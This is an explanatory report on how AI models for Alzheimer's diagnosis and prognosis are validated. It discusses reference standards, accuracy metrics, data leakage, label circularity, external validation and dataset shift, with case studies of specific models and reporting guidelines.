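# Validating AI Models for the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Alzheimer's Disease Before Clinical Use

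## What does an AI model for Alzheimer's disease predict, and how is its answer checked?

Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause of dementia, a loss of memory and thinking severe enough to end a person's independence. Its two hallmarks in the brain are amyloid, a protein that builds up in plaques between nerve cells, and tau, a protein that forms tangles inside them. Researchers train AI models to recognise or forecast the disease from brain scans, blood and spinal fluid tests, memory scores and doctors' notes. They test a model by comparing its answers with a reference standard, the diagnosis or test result they treat as the truth. Alzheimer's has several such standards, which often give conflicting results. A claim like "90% accurate" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the model predicted and which standard its developers used.

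### The disease and the dementia it may cause

Plaques and tangles, together called Alzheimer's pathology, appear long before symptoms. In *Revised criteria for the diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer’s disease*, Jack, Andrews and colleagues (2024) put this symptom-free period at 15 to 20 years or more. They estimate that over half of people without symptoms who learn in their mid-70s that they have the pathology may die of something else before symptoms appear.

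Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is the stage between normal ageing and dementia. A person with MCI does measurably worse on tests of thinking or memory but still manages daily life mostly without help. Doctors call MCI amnestic when it affects memory. Specialists also number the stages from 1 to 6. *Perspectives from Alzheimer's Disease Research Centers site directors on the early steps* describes stages 1 and 2 as cognition still in the normal range, stage 3 as essentially MCI, and stages 4 to 6 as mild, moderate and severe dementia.

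Experts disagree about whether someone with Alzheimer's pathology but no symptoms has the disease. For Jack and colleagues, one abnormal core biomarker (a measurable sign of amyloid or early tau change) is enough. The International Working Group, a rival panel, also requires symptoms that fit the disease and would call the symptom-free person "at risk", according to *From clinical judgment to biology*. If a model says that a symptom-free 70-year-old with amyloid in the brain has Alzheimer's, its answer is correct under the first definition but a false positive under the second.

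Other diseases complicate diagnosis further because their symptoms can overlap with those of Alzheimer's. In dementia with Lewy bodies, clumps of a third protein, alpha-synuclein, damage the brain, and patients may have visual hallucinations, fluctuating alertness and the stiff, slow movement of Parkinson's disease. Vascular dementia comes from diseased blood vessels. Frontotemporal dementia typically starts with changes in behaviour or language, but about a fifth of people with frontotemporal degeneration have early memory trouble, which looks like Alzheimer's.

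Many patients have more than one disease. *Neuropathological diagnoses and clinical correlates in older adults in Brazil* covers 287 people with dementia whose brains pathologists examined after death. Of the 132 with Alzheimer's disease, 61 also had a second disease. Doctors rarely spot such mixtures. In *Improving the identification of dementia with Lewy bodies*, autopsies showed that 22 people had both Alzheimer's and Lewy body disease. Their doctors had diagnosed both diseases in none of them at the first assessment and in five at the last.

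### Four different tasks

Xia, Duffner and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic and prognostic multimodal prediction models in Alzheimer's disease*, reviewed 138 studies of models that combine at least two kinds of patient data. Nearly all of the models did one of four things (some studies attempted several):

- Forecast whether a person with MCI will go on to Alzheimer's dementia, usually within two to four years. This was by far the favourite, with 89 studies.
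- Name the present syndrome, that is, sort people into those with memory complaints only, those with MCI and those with dementia (26 studies).
- Detect amyloid, tau or loss of nerve tissue in the brain now (19 studies).
- Name the cause, by telling Alzheimer's dementia from other dementias (13 studies). Given how much trouble doctors have here, it is odd that so few developers have tried.

Most of the inputs are data that memory clinics already collect. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) measures the volume of brain regions such as the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Positron emission tomography (PET) uses a radioactive tracer to show where the brain uses sugar or where amyloid has built up. Laboratories measure amyloid and tau in spinal fluid and, more recently, in blood. Other inputs include cognitive tests such as the 30-point Mini-Mental State Examination, *APOE* gene variants,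 medical history, age, sex and education. Some newer models use clinical notes or recordings of a patient's speech. Xia and colleagues found no model that used computed tomography, although patients often get that scan during diagnosis.

A forecast must also specify a time horizon. If a model predicts that a person will develop dementia and they do so in year four, the prediction is wrong for a three-year horizon but right for a five-year one. Xia and colleagues found that the same model's performance could change when its developers changed the horizon.

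### What counts as the right answer

Most of these studies use a doctor's diagnosis as the reference standard. Two large comparisons with autopsy show roughly how often that diagnosis is wrong.

Vöglein, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of clinical diagnosis in neurodegenerative diseases*, looked up the diagnoses that German hospitals had given to 455 people whose brains were in a Munich brain bank. The doctors had recognised 77.3% of the Alzheimer's cases and had correctly avoided that diagnosis in 89.5% of the other cases. Both figures probably overstate the doctors' accuracy. When a patient had received several diagnoses over the years, the researchers counted the right one if anyone had ever made it. The other cases also included people with Huntington's disease and motor neuron disease, which few doctors would mistake for Alzheimer's.

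Beach, Monsell and colleagues set a harder test in *Diagnostic Accuracy of the Clinical Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, with 919 people who all had dementia and whom specialists at US research centres had seen between 2005 and 2010. The specialists correctly identified 70.9% to 87.3% of Alzheimer's cases and correctly ruled out the disease in 44.3% to 70.8% of the other cases. For the same patients and doctors, these figures varied only with whether a "possible" Alzheimer's diagnosis counted along with a "probable" one, and with how many plaques and tangles a brain needed to qualify as having the disease. Of the 271 people to whom the specialists had given some other diagnosis, 107 had Alzheimer's disease.

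Alzheimer's disease is hardest to diagnose early, which is also when AI could be most useful. *On gaps of clinical diagnosis of dementia subtypes* compares doctors' diagnoses with autopsy findings at each stage of the disease. At the mildest stage, doctors diagnosed Alzheimer's in 621 people, and autopsies found Alzheimer's alone in 298 of them (48%). Another 200 had both Alzheimer's and Lewy body disease, and counting those diagnoses as correct rather than wrong raises the figure to 80%. Anyone who evaluates a model also has to decide how to count mixed disease, and that decision can change the result more than any improvement to the model would.

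Doctors' diagnostic errors also follow patterns. Goodheart, Brazier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards optimizing the diagnosis of Lewy body dementia*, found 1,020 people with Lewy bodies in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, among 8,188 autopsies from US research centres. Doctors had recognised Lewy body dementia in 41% of these people and had diagnosed Alzheimer's disease but not Lewy body dementia in 47%. Women made up 46% of the missed cases but 23% of the recognised ones. A model trained on such diagnoses learns the doctors' systematic errors along with their skill, and testing it against the same kind of diagnosis will not reveal those errors.

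Amyloid PET and spinal fluid tests detect the pathology more directly. *Amyloid PET and clinical management in a diverse, cognitively impaired population* (Windon, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2025) reports on New IDEAS, a study of 5,757 US patients with MCI or dementia. After the scan, dementia specialists withdrew an Alzheimer's diagnosis from 22% to 26% of patients, depending on ethnic group, and added one for 5% to 7%. In studies that compared scans with later autopsies, scans using the approved tracers were positive in more than 90% of patients with substantial plaques and negative in at least 88% of those without.

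These tests also have limits. Amyloid PET misses sparse plaques and cannot establish that amyloid is causing the patient's illness. In the earlier IDEAS study, up to 52.2% of people whom specialists had diagnosed with a non-Alzheimer's dementia had a positive scan. Some had the wrong diagnosis and others presumably had two diseases, but the scan cannot distinguish between the two groups. Errors can also pass from one test to the next, because manufacturers validated PET against autopsy and spinal fluid tests against PET, and researchers now judge blood tests against spinal fluid tests.

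Autopsy comes closest to a final answer, but it is too late to help the patient and is available only for people who donated their brains. It can also find disease that developed after the last clinic visit. Pathologists still have to choose diagnostic cutoffs, as the Beach figures show, and Vöglein and colleagues assigned each brain a single main disease even when they had recorded several.

The quality of a clinical diagnosis depends on who made it and with what tests. Palmqvist, Tideman and colleagues (2024), in *Blood Biomarkers to Detect Alzheimer Disease in Primary Care and Secondary Care*, found that Swedish primary care doctors identified Alzheimer's disease correctly in 61% of patients after an examination, cognitive tests and a CT scan. Dementia specialists were correct in 73%, and a blood test for amyloid and tau was correct in 91%. In a follow-up study of 1,310 patients, doctors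 reconsidered their diagnoses after seeing the blood result, and accuracy rose from 65% to 93% in primary care and from 74% to 89% among specialists (Alzheimer's Association, *Alzheimer's Blood Test Could Bring Highly Accurate Diagnosis into Everyday Clinical Care*, 2026). So testing a model against a family doctor's diagnosis from 2019 is quite different from testing it against a memory clinic's diagnosis from 2026, even if both are recorded as Alzheimer's.

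Yu, Mulholland and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal AI for Alzheimer Disease Diagnosis*, reviewed 66 studies and could not judge whether the reference standard was sound in 50 of them, because those studies described it in too little detail.

### Why equal accuracy can hide different answers

A model that always gave the same diagnosis as dementia specialists would score 100% when checked against their diagnoses, but it would still be mediocre at predicting what is in the brain. In the first IDEAS study, 63.8% of the people with a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease had a positive amyloid PET scan, so about 36 of every 100 people the model diagnosed with Alzheimer's would have little or no amyloid. The gap may be smaller in an ordinary clinic, because IDEAS left out many textbook cases.

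The comparison group matters as much. A relative could often tell people with established dementia from healthy volunteers. Predicting which of 100 people with MCI will have dementia in three years is much harder, so 85% accuracy there would be a far greater achievement than 85% on the first task.

Two models can be equally accurate on the same task and the same patients but make different mistakes. In a hypothetical clinic with 200 patients, for example, amyloid PET finds amyloid in 80, and a model predicts each patient's scan result from cheaper data.

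| | Amyloid on PET | No amyloid on PET | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model positive | 68 | 24 | 92 |
| Model negative | 12 | 96 | 108 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The model is right about 68 + 96 = 164 patients, an accuracy of 82%. Four other measures use the same table:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags: 68 of 80, or 85%.
- Specificity is the share of people without it whom the model clears: 96 of 120, or 80%.
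- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive results that are correct: 68 of 92, or 74%.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative results that are correct: 96 of 108, or 89%.

Patients and doctors mostly want the predictive values, because they already have a result and want to know how likely it is to be correct. These values change with prevalence, the share of tested people who have the condition (40% here), so they do not apply to a clinic where prevalence is different.

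Suppose a second model finds only 50 of the 80 people with amyloid but correctly clears 114 of the 120 without it. Like the first model, it is right about 164 patients. It misses 30 people with amyloid, compared with 12 for the first model, but raises 6 false alarms instead of 24. Accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer either model. Even a model that told all 200 patients they had no amyloid would be 60% accurate.

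Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which it counts as positive. A lower cutoff catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. Researchers often avoid committing to a cutoff by reporting the AUC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible cutoff. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting half. The invented clinic has 80 × 120 = 9,600 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.90 means the model ranks the equivalent of 8,640 of them correctly. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. For forecasts, the C-index similarly measures how often people who decline sooner get higher risk scores.

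When a diagnosis is a simple yes or no, as a doctor's is, the AUC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity. For the German hospital doctors, it is about 0.83. Many published models have a higher AUC, but most of them were never checked against autopsy results, so their scores don't show that they diagnose Alzheimer's better than doctors do.

### What a wrong answer costs the patient

A person with a false positive is wrongly told that they have, or will get, Alzheimer's disease. They may stop driving, rearrange their finances or give up work, and their doctor may stop looking for the real cause of their symptoms. Diagnosis also affects care. In the New IDEAS study, doctors changed medication or counselling for 59% of patients after an amyloid scan.

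Errors matter more now that doctors give people with MCI or mild dementia antibodies such as lecanemab, which remove amyloid from the brain. Treatment requires proof of amyloid. If a model only decides who gets the confirming test, a false positive leads to an unnecessary scan and some weeks of worry, but if the model's answer replaces the test, the patient may receive infusions to remove amyloid they don't have, at the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. Similar errors have happened without AI. Jack and colleagues recall that early antibody trials enrolled people on a clinical diagnosis alone, and 30% of those people turned out to have normal amyloid scans.

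A false negative can keep a patient from getting the confirming test. Because the drugs are meant for the early stages of the disease, a patient whose doctor corrects the mistake two years later may no longer qualify for them.

How much harm a wrong prediction does depends on how well the drugs work, a dispute that a model's accuracy can't settle. Nonino, Minozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia*, pooled 17 trials with 20,342 participants. According to Cochrane's summary, *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer’s drugs show no clinically meaningful effect*, the effects on cognitive decline and dementia severity were absent or trivial, and the risk of brain swelling and bleeding rose. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that many Alzheimer's researchers objected to the design of the review, which covered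 seven different antibodies. If the review is right, missing a candidate for treatment does little harm, while wrongly treating someone does considerable harm. If its critics are right about the newer antibodies, missing a patient is more harmful and a lower cutoff makes sense.

### Where the data come from

Developers rarely collect their own patients. They use research cohorts, groups of volunteers whom scientists examine repeatedly, often for years. Four names come up constantly:

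- The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) recruits from communities in the United States and offers MRI, PET and genetic data. Xia and colleagues found it behind 92 of their 138 studies.
- The National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC) pools records from dozens of US research centres. It is much larger, with roughly 53,000 people by the figures of Yu and colleagues, and many of its participants eventually come to autopsy.
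- The Australian Imaging, Biomarkers and Lifestyle study (AIBL) has several hundred participants in the version that Yu and colleagues describe, with a mean age of 73.5.
- The Open Access Series of Imaging Studies (OASIS) is a set of brain scan collections, some of which include much younger adults.

Joining such a cohort requires time, travel and some trust in medical research, and not everyone has these. Goodheart and colleagues list limited racial, ethnic and educational diversity among NACC's weaknesses. New IDEAS shows how hard it is to recruit a diverse cohort even when researchers try. The team wanted at least 2,000 Black and 2,000 Latino patients. By February 2022 it had enrolled 223 and 175, against 1,892 from all other groups. It had to close the study to everyone else for a time, and still ended with only 1,248 Black and 1,166 Latino participants. Most of the cohorts used for today's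 models were recruited without an effort on that scale, and Yu and colleagues rated 40 of the 66 studies they reviewed at high risk of bias because of unrepresentative or poorly reported patient selection.

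## Does a model that works in research data work in other clinics?

A model that works in research data usually works less well in other clinics. Some of the drop is real, because patients in an ordinary clinic differ from the volunteers in a research cohort. The rest appears because the developers made a mistake in the first test that made the model look better than it was. Recruiting more varied patients helps with the real part of the drop but doesn't fix the mistakes, so readers of these studies need to check for both differences between patients and errors in testing.

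### How a test score becomes too high

A developer normally trains the model on one part of the data, the training set, and measures its accuracy on the rest, the test set, which stands in for future patients. This only works if the model receives no information about the test set beforehand. When it does, researchers call the problem data leakage.

Leakage happens easily with brain scans. An MRI scan is a stack of flat slices, so a developer can turn 200 scans into thousands of pictures. If the developer shuffles the pictures before splitting them into training and test sets, slices of the same brain end up in both. Those slices look much alike, so the model can score well by matching each brain to its label from training, without learning anything about Alzheimer's disease.

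In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) measured how much leakage inflates accuracy. They used scans from OASIS to train and test three standard image-recognition networks on telling 100 people with Alzheimer's disease from 100 healthy people. The networks classified 66% to 69% of test slices correctly when all of a person's slices stayed on the same side of the split, and 94% to 99% when the slices were shuffled first, so that one person's slices could appear in both the training and test sets.

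They then repeated the experiment after randomly assigning fake diagnoses to the 200 people. Brain scans can't reveal a random diagnosis, so the networks should have been right about half the time. With a split by person, they were. With a split by slice, they were right about 95% of the time, which they could only have done by recognising people whose other slices were in the training data.

Leakage inflates accuracy most in small studies. With only 34 people, accuracy fell to between 54% and 57% when the data were split by person, but was 99% when they were split by slice. A near-perfect result from a few dozen patients is therefore a reason for suspicion. The size of the gap also depends on the networks. Those in this study had memorised their training data, and better-trained ones would probably have beaten 66%. Yagis and colleagues cite another team that used data from 666 people in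 ADNI and got 79% accuracy with a split by person and 100% with a split by slice.

Leakage can also happen when no person is in both the training and test sets. Suppose a developer has 10,000 measurements for each of 200 people and wants to keep the 20 that best separate patients from healthy people. With so many measurements, some will separate the two groups by chance. If the developer picks the best 20 using all 200 people and only then sets 40 aside for testing, those 40 have already influenced the choice, so the test will seem to confirm even measurements that were picked by chance. The developer should split the data first and choose the measurements using only the training set.

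Tuning a model on the test set is a subtler mistake. Developers try many versions of a model, with different settings, and may be tempted to report the one that did best on the test set. If 20 versions are all truly 70% accurate and are tested on the same 100 people, chance typically moves each measured accuracy by four or five points. If the versions make their errors independently, the best one will score about 78%, eight points above its true accuracy. Real versions resemble one another, so the inflation is smaller, but developers can eliminate it only by choosing the version on separate data and using the test set once.

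For studies that follow people over years, Otapo, Khodabandelou and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, warn against filling a gap in an early visit with a value from a later one. A model that receives such a value is making its prediction with information that was not available at the early visit.

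In *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, Young, Gates and colleagues (2025) sorted 44 studies by their risk of leakage. The 27 low-risk studies, which had confirmed that they split their data by person, reported accuracies of 66% to 90%. The six high-risk studies reported 95% to 99%. This comparison is rough because the studies attempted different tasks and the reviewers graded them on their own unvalidated scale, but the difference fits the experimental results well.

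Young and colleagues also report that high-risk studies fell from 66.7% of the total in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023. The earlier period had only three studies, two of them high-risk, so the drop is weak evidence of progress. Papers that split data by slice are not hard to find. *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification* lists nine MRI studies that did so and reported no control for leakage.

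### Inputs that already contain the answer

Even a perfectly clean split between training and test data does not prevent label circularity, which occurs when one of the model's inputs was used to set the label. In the first phase of ADNI, researchers assigned people to the normal, MCI or Alzheimer's group partly by their scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) and the Clinical Dementia Rating, an interview-based scale of severity. A model that predicts the group from these scores is mostly learning the researchers' rule.

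In *Anatomical Grounding and Leakage-Aware Multimodal Contrastive Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Classification*, Nicolae and Mocanu (2026) tested a model that sorted people from ADNI into the three groups, for which guessing would be right a third of the time. The model was 58.7% accurate with MRI scans alone, 73.0% when they added the volumes of four brain regions, and 87.3% when they added cognitive scores instead of the volumes. They treat the last result as an artefact of the labels, not as a success. The test set had only 63 scans, so each figure could be off by about 12 points, but that is too little to explain the gap between 58.7% and 87.3%.

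The cognitive scores also seem to have made the model worse at reading scans. Nicolae and Mocanu tested the image part by itself on telling MCI from normal cognition. It scored 73.8% when trained alongside brain volumes and 52.4%, close to guessing, when trained alongside cognitive scores. The scores made the answer so easy to get that training did little to teach the image part to detect shrinkage. The test used 42 scans, so this is suggestive at best. If it holds up, a hospital that bought the model with the higher overall accuracy would get the one that is worse at reading scans.

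Whether an input is circular depends on what the model is predicting. A memory score is a fair input for predicting an amyloid scan, because nobody used the score to decide what the scan showed, but not for predicting a diagnosis that a doctor based on that score. Forecasts are partly circular. Today's score is legitimate information about the future, but a person just above the cutoff for dementia needs only a slightly worse result on the same test to count as having progressed. Otapo and colleagues address this by permitting a different set of inputs for each task.

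The problem is common. Before listing well-performing models, Xia and colleagues excluded 79 because their developers had used inputs that helped define the outcome, trained on fewer than 100 people or not described their participants.

### What counts as a test on new people

Researchers use several kinds of test, and "validated" can refer to any of them:

- Internal validation uses people from the same cohort. The developer either sets some aside or uses cross-validation, which means dividing everyone into, say, five groups, training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating until each group has had its turn.
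- Temporal validation uses later patients from the same place. It can detect changes in practice over time, but the scanners, laboratory and doctors are often the same.
- Geographic validation uses patients from other hospitals or countries.
- Leave-one-cohort-out validation needs several cohorts. The developer trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and rotates. The results show how much performance varies from place to place. However, developers usually train the final model on all the cohorts together, and nobody has then tested that exact model on strangers.

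External validation, in the strict sense, means testing a finished model, unchanged, on people from a source that wasn't used to build it. Much published work doesn't meet this definition because researchers changed the model before testing it. For example, many of the cross-cohort studies listed in *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2026) used domain adaptation, in which researchers adjust the model with data from the new cohort before testing it there. Their results are useful to a hospital willing to make the same adjustment, but they don't show how well the model would work if the hospital installed it as is.

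Preventing leakage is not enough to ensure that a model performs as well on external data. Otapo and colleagues kept each person's visits together, blocked circular inputs and checked every version of their model for leaks. Their AUC for diagnosis was 0.935 in cross-validation on ADNI and two smaller cohorts, but 0.763 on OASIS-3, which they had held back for external testing. An unrelated clinic might have been a harder test, because one of the training cohorts, OASIS-2, is a sister collection to OASIS-3.

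### Why the next clinic is different

A drop like that comes from dataset shift, a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it meets in use. Scanners are the obvious source, because machines with different magnets and settings produce images with different contrast, and software may then measure a different volume for the same hippocampus. Blood test kits from different manufacturers also give different raw values for the same protein. Language matters for any model that uses memory tests, speech or clinical notes. A word list may be easier to remember in English than in Malay, and a cutoff from one version of a test may not suit another.

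ADNI selected people with memory-related MCI and Alzheimer's disease, while a memory clinic sees whoever family doctors refer. This changes the case mix, which is the range of diseases, ages and degrees of severity among the patients. A different case mix can lower the AUC even if the scanners, the tests and the model all work exactly as before.

For example, suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group, and people with Alzheimer's score on average 1.8 standard deviations above healthy volunteers. The AUC is then 0.90. Now suppose the comparison group is instead clinic patients with depression, poor sleep or small strokes, whose average score is halfway between those of the original two groups. The AUC falls to 0.74, even though the Alzheimer's patients' scores haven't changed, because the two groups being compared now overlap more.

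Drops of this size occur in practice. *Alzheimer's disease diagnosis support for brain perfusion SPECT scans* cites a classifier with an AUC of 0.96 in ADNI and 0.76 in a memory clinic. In *Machine-learning models for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis using neuroimaging data*, Akhavan Aghdam, Bozdag and Saeed (2025) reran published models and also saw performance fall on a second cohort when they kept the other computing conditions constant.

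Martin, Biondo and colleagues (2025), in *Neuroimaging‐based artificial intelligence for predicting dementia progression*, trained models on ADNI and NACC scans and tested them on scans from 1,140 ordinary patients at a South London hospital trust, about 40% of whom did not describe themselves as white British. The models distinguished people who later received a dementia diagnosis from those with no such record in 65% to 69% of cases. Performance fell partly because the researchers had trained the models to separate Alzheimer's dementia from healthy ageing, but tested them on predicting any dementia at least three months before diagnosis.

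Martin and colleagues still call the models effective because patients with higher scores tended to be diagnosed earlier. Each extra 10 percentage points of predicted probability was associated with a 14% to 17% higher rate of diagnosis. The scores can therefore be informative across a group of patients even if they are wrong for one in three.

Some models transfer better to new data. *LoV3D* (2026) describes a model that analyses series of MRI scans. Without retraining, the model sorted 621 people in AIBL into normal, MCI and dementia with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 73.4% for the best earlier result the paper cites. If each of the three groups counts equally, the model's accuracy is 74.2%, which is the fairer guide for a clinic with a different mix of patients.

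Developers can also try to train a model to be less sensitive to shift, but so far the gains look modest. In *Higher-Order Domain Generalization in Magnetic Resonance-Based Assessment of Alzheimer's Disease* (2026), one such method raised a combined measure of accuracy by an average of 2.4 percentage points across three unseen cohorts.

### How often developers test elsewhere

Xia's and Young's reviews, cited earlier in this report, counted external validations. Three other reviews did something similar: *Artificial Intelligence for Diagnostic and Prognostic Prediction in Cognitive and Neurodegenerative Disorders* (Mdluli, Chang and colleagues, 2026), *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease* (Menezes, Barbosa and Rodrigues, 2026), and *The Clinical Generalizability Gap in AI-Based Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* (Afrashtehmehr, Moghaddasi and colleagues,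 2026).

| Review | Studies | Literature covered | Tested elsewhere | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mdluli and colleagues | 20 | To December 2025 | 7 (35%) | Very small sample of the field |
| Young and colleagues | 44 | 2015 to May 2025 | 7 (16%) | Deep learning only; 40 studies date from 2020–2023 |
| Xia and colleagues | 138 | To January 2024 | 13 or 14 (about 10%) | No assessment of study quality |
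| Afrashtehmehr and colleagues | 56 | 2013 to 2023 | 7% | Counts validation at several centres, a different measure |
| Menezes and colleagues | 278 | 2016 to April 2026 | About 4% | No formal tool for rating bias |

The percentages differ because the reviewers chose different studies and defined an external test differently. None is a good estimate for the whole field. The review by Menezes and colleagues is the largest and most recent of the five, but its search of several databases found only 568 records, two of them duplicates. Xia and colleagues found more than 20,000 records on a narrower topic. About two thirds of models had no external test even in the most favourable count.

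Mdluli and colleagues also report that none of their 20 studies formally assessed calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed outcomes. They rated 19 of the studies at high risk of bias and could not judge the risk for the other one. The Amsterdam team discussed below, whose study was not among the 20, did check calibration.

When developers do test a model on data from elsewhere, performance usually drops. Xia and colleagues found a lower AUC in the new data in 8 of 11 studies, though accuracy fell in only 3 of the 6 studies that reported it. These counts are small and don't show how far performance fell. They may also understate the problem, since a team whose model failed on new data has less reason to publish.

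The source of the outside data also matters. Endrizzi, Ragni and colleagues (2026), in *The landscape of artificial intelligence in neurodegenerative diseases*, reviewed 1,186 studies and concluded that external validations do not use geographically and demographically diverse data. A model trained on one group of well-educated American volunteers and tested on another may technically pass an external test, but the result is little evidence that it would work in a clinic in Brazil.

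Averaging the published results does not solve these problems, because if many studies overestimate performance, their average will too. *Deep Learning and Machine Learning for Early Detection of Alzheimer's Disease* pools 30 studies and reports an AUC of 0.962, but notes that studies with only internal validation often reported inflated figures.

### One model, two new cohorts

Honey, van Maurik and colleagues (2025), in *Individualized prediction of clinical progression to dementia using plasma biomarkers*, give a clear example of how much the choice of test cohort matters. They built their model at a specialist memory clinic in Amsterdam from 253 people with MCI, 99 of whom later developed dementia. The model uses age, sex, MMSE score and one or two blood proteins.

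The model is a Cox regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each characteristic speeds up or slows down progression. In the version that includes GFAP, a protein from the brain's support cells, each standard deviation increase in GFAP multiplies the rate of progression to dementia by 1.89. The baseline chance of staying free of dementia for three years is 80%. If that baseline describes an average patient, someone whose GFAP is one standard deviation higher has a 66% chance (0.80^1.89), so their three-year risk of dementia is 34% instead of 20%.

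The team then applied the model, with the same weights, to two other groups of people with MCI. The first was 782 people from MEMENTO, a French study of patients from 26 memory clinics, and the second was 265 people from AIBL, the Australian cohort. The table gives the C-index for each version of the model (p-tau181 and p-tau217 are forms of tau in the blood).

| Outcome and blood markers | Amsterdam | MEMENTO | AIBL |
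|---|---|---|---|
| Any dementia, GFAP | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Alzheimer's dementia, GFAP and p-tau181 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Any dementia, p-tau217 | 0.75 | Not tested | 0.54 |

The model did better in the French cohort, MEMENTO, than in the Amsterdam cohort where it was developed. In the Australian cohort, AIBL, even the version that scored best in Amsterdam was barely better than chance at predicting which of two people would develop dementia first. The model's predicted risks also matched the observed risks well in MEMENTO and less well in AIBL.

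Honey and colleagues think recruitment is the main reason. Both new cohorts were older than the Amsterdam patients, so age alone can't explain why problems appeared only in AIBL. But MEMENTO's participants, like Amsterdam's, had come to a memory clinic, while AIBL recruited volunteers from the general population. The team argues that a wider range of illnesses and age-related changes determines who declines among such volunteers.

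This is plausible, but comparing two cohorts is not enough to settle it. AIBL's participants were also the oldest, with a median age of 76 against 66 in Amsterdam, and had check-ups every 18 months instead of every year. A shortage of dementia cases probably does not explain the AIBL result, because 42% of that group developed dementia, compared with 39% in Amsterdam and 17% in MEMENTO. Differences between laboratories are also an unlikely cause, because the team had put the blood values on a common statistical scale before comparing cohorts. An ordinary clinic would not have its values adjusted this way, and the team's online calculator accepts only values from one measuring platform and particular batches of test kits.

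The paper's abstract says that the models "are robust in a memory clinic setting" but leaves out the Australian result, where the model failed one of its two external tests.

### The Cambridge model

Lee, Vaghari and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and interpretable AI-guided marker for early dementia prediction*, also tested their model on clinic patients in two countries. The model uses two cognitive scores and the density of grey matter around the hippocampus to predict whether a person with MCI will progress to Alzheimer's dementia within three years.

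The University of Cambridge's press release, *Artificial intelligence outperforms clinical tests at predicting progress of Alzheimer’s disease* (2024), reports that the algorithm correctly identified 82% of those who developed Alzheimer's and 81% of those who did not. According to the paper, these figures come from cross-validation on 410 people in ADNI. Most readers would assume they came from the 900 patients at memory clinics in the UK and Singapore, whom the press release mentions just before the figures.

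The 272 British patients had no follow-up data, so the team could not test the model's forecasts on them and could only check whether it gave higher scores to patients with worse current diagnoses. It did, but it put 97% of those with Alzheimer's and 91% of those with other neurodegenerative diseases in its progressive categories, so it would be little use for telling the diseases apart.

Singapore provided the real test. The team had later diagnoses for 387 people there, and had sorted them into three groups using only data from their first visit. The paper gives percentages, from which the number of people follows:

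| Forecast at first visit | People | Developed Alzheimer's dementia within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 189 | 1 (0.5%) |
| Slow progression | 111 | 21 (18.9%) |
| Rapid progression | 87 | 36 (41.4%) |

Researchers trained the model on American volunteers, and it also did well in Singapore, where a forecast of "stable" was wrong for one person in 189. The doctors' categories separated people less sharply: 3.2% of those with normal cognition, 11.8% of those with mild MCI and 30.6% of those with moderate MCI progressed.

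However, it doesn't reproduce the 82% and 81%. If both progressive groups count as positive, the model identified 57 of the 58 people who developed Alzheimer's dementia but correctly ruled out only 57% of those who did not. If only the rapid group counts, it identified 62% and ruled out 84%. Both calculations assume everyone completed three years of follow-up. About a third of the 387 people had normal cognition at the start, which makes the group easier to classify. Among the 108 people with moderate MCI, who had the most to gain from a forecast, neither progressive group differed significantly from the 108 as a whole.

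The press release also calls the model "around three times more accurate" than standard care. This claim probably comes from two hazard ratios in the paper, 3.42 and 2.84. They measure how steeply the rate of progression rises with the model's score or risk group, not how often the model is right.

### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI ask of a study

Researchers have written two guidelines that would expose most of these problems. TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of prediction models. Researchers following it state where and when they found their participants, how they determined the outcome, why the sample was large enough, how they handled missing data, how they divided the data for training and testing, and how well the model performed, with margins of error. Following the checklist makes a study transparent but doesn't ensure that its methods are sound. For example,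 a team that split its data by slice could still meet the reporting requirement by saying so.

PROBAST+AI is for people who read such studies and have to decide whether to believe them. It covers four areas:

- Participants: did the study include the kind of people who will face the model in practice? Healthy volunteers as the comparison group are a bad sign.
- Predictors: did the researchers measure the inputs in the same way for everyone, and would a doctor have them at the time of the prediction?
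- Outcome: did someone determine the outcome without knowing the inputs? Honey and colleagues did this for the blood results, which the doctors making later diagnoses did not use.
- Analysis: were there enough patients, did the researchers treat missing data properly, and did they prevent leakage and check calibration?

Most studies have flaws in their analysis that could bias their results. *A critical review and classification of dementia risk assessment tools* applied PROBAST, the predecessor of PROBAST+AI, to 49 studies and rated 41 at high risk of bias. Typical faults were dropping participants from the final analysis, choosing predictors by an arbitrary statistical cutoff and ignoring overfitting. High risk of bias is similarly common in intensive-care research. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Models for ICU Length of Stay Prediction* gave 25 of 33 studies that rating under PROBAST+AI,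 again mainly because of the analysis.

A high-risk rating means that the study can't show that the model is good, though it could still be. The rating tools take a lot of work to apply, and Xia and colleagues found the existing ones impractical for models that combine many kinds of data.

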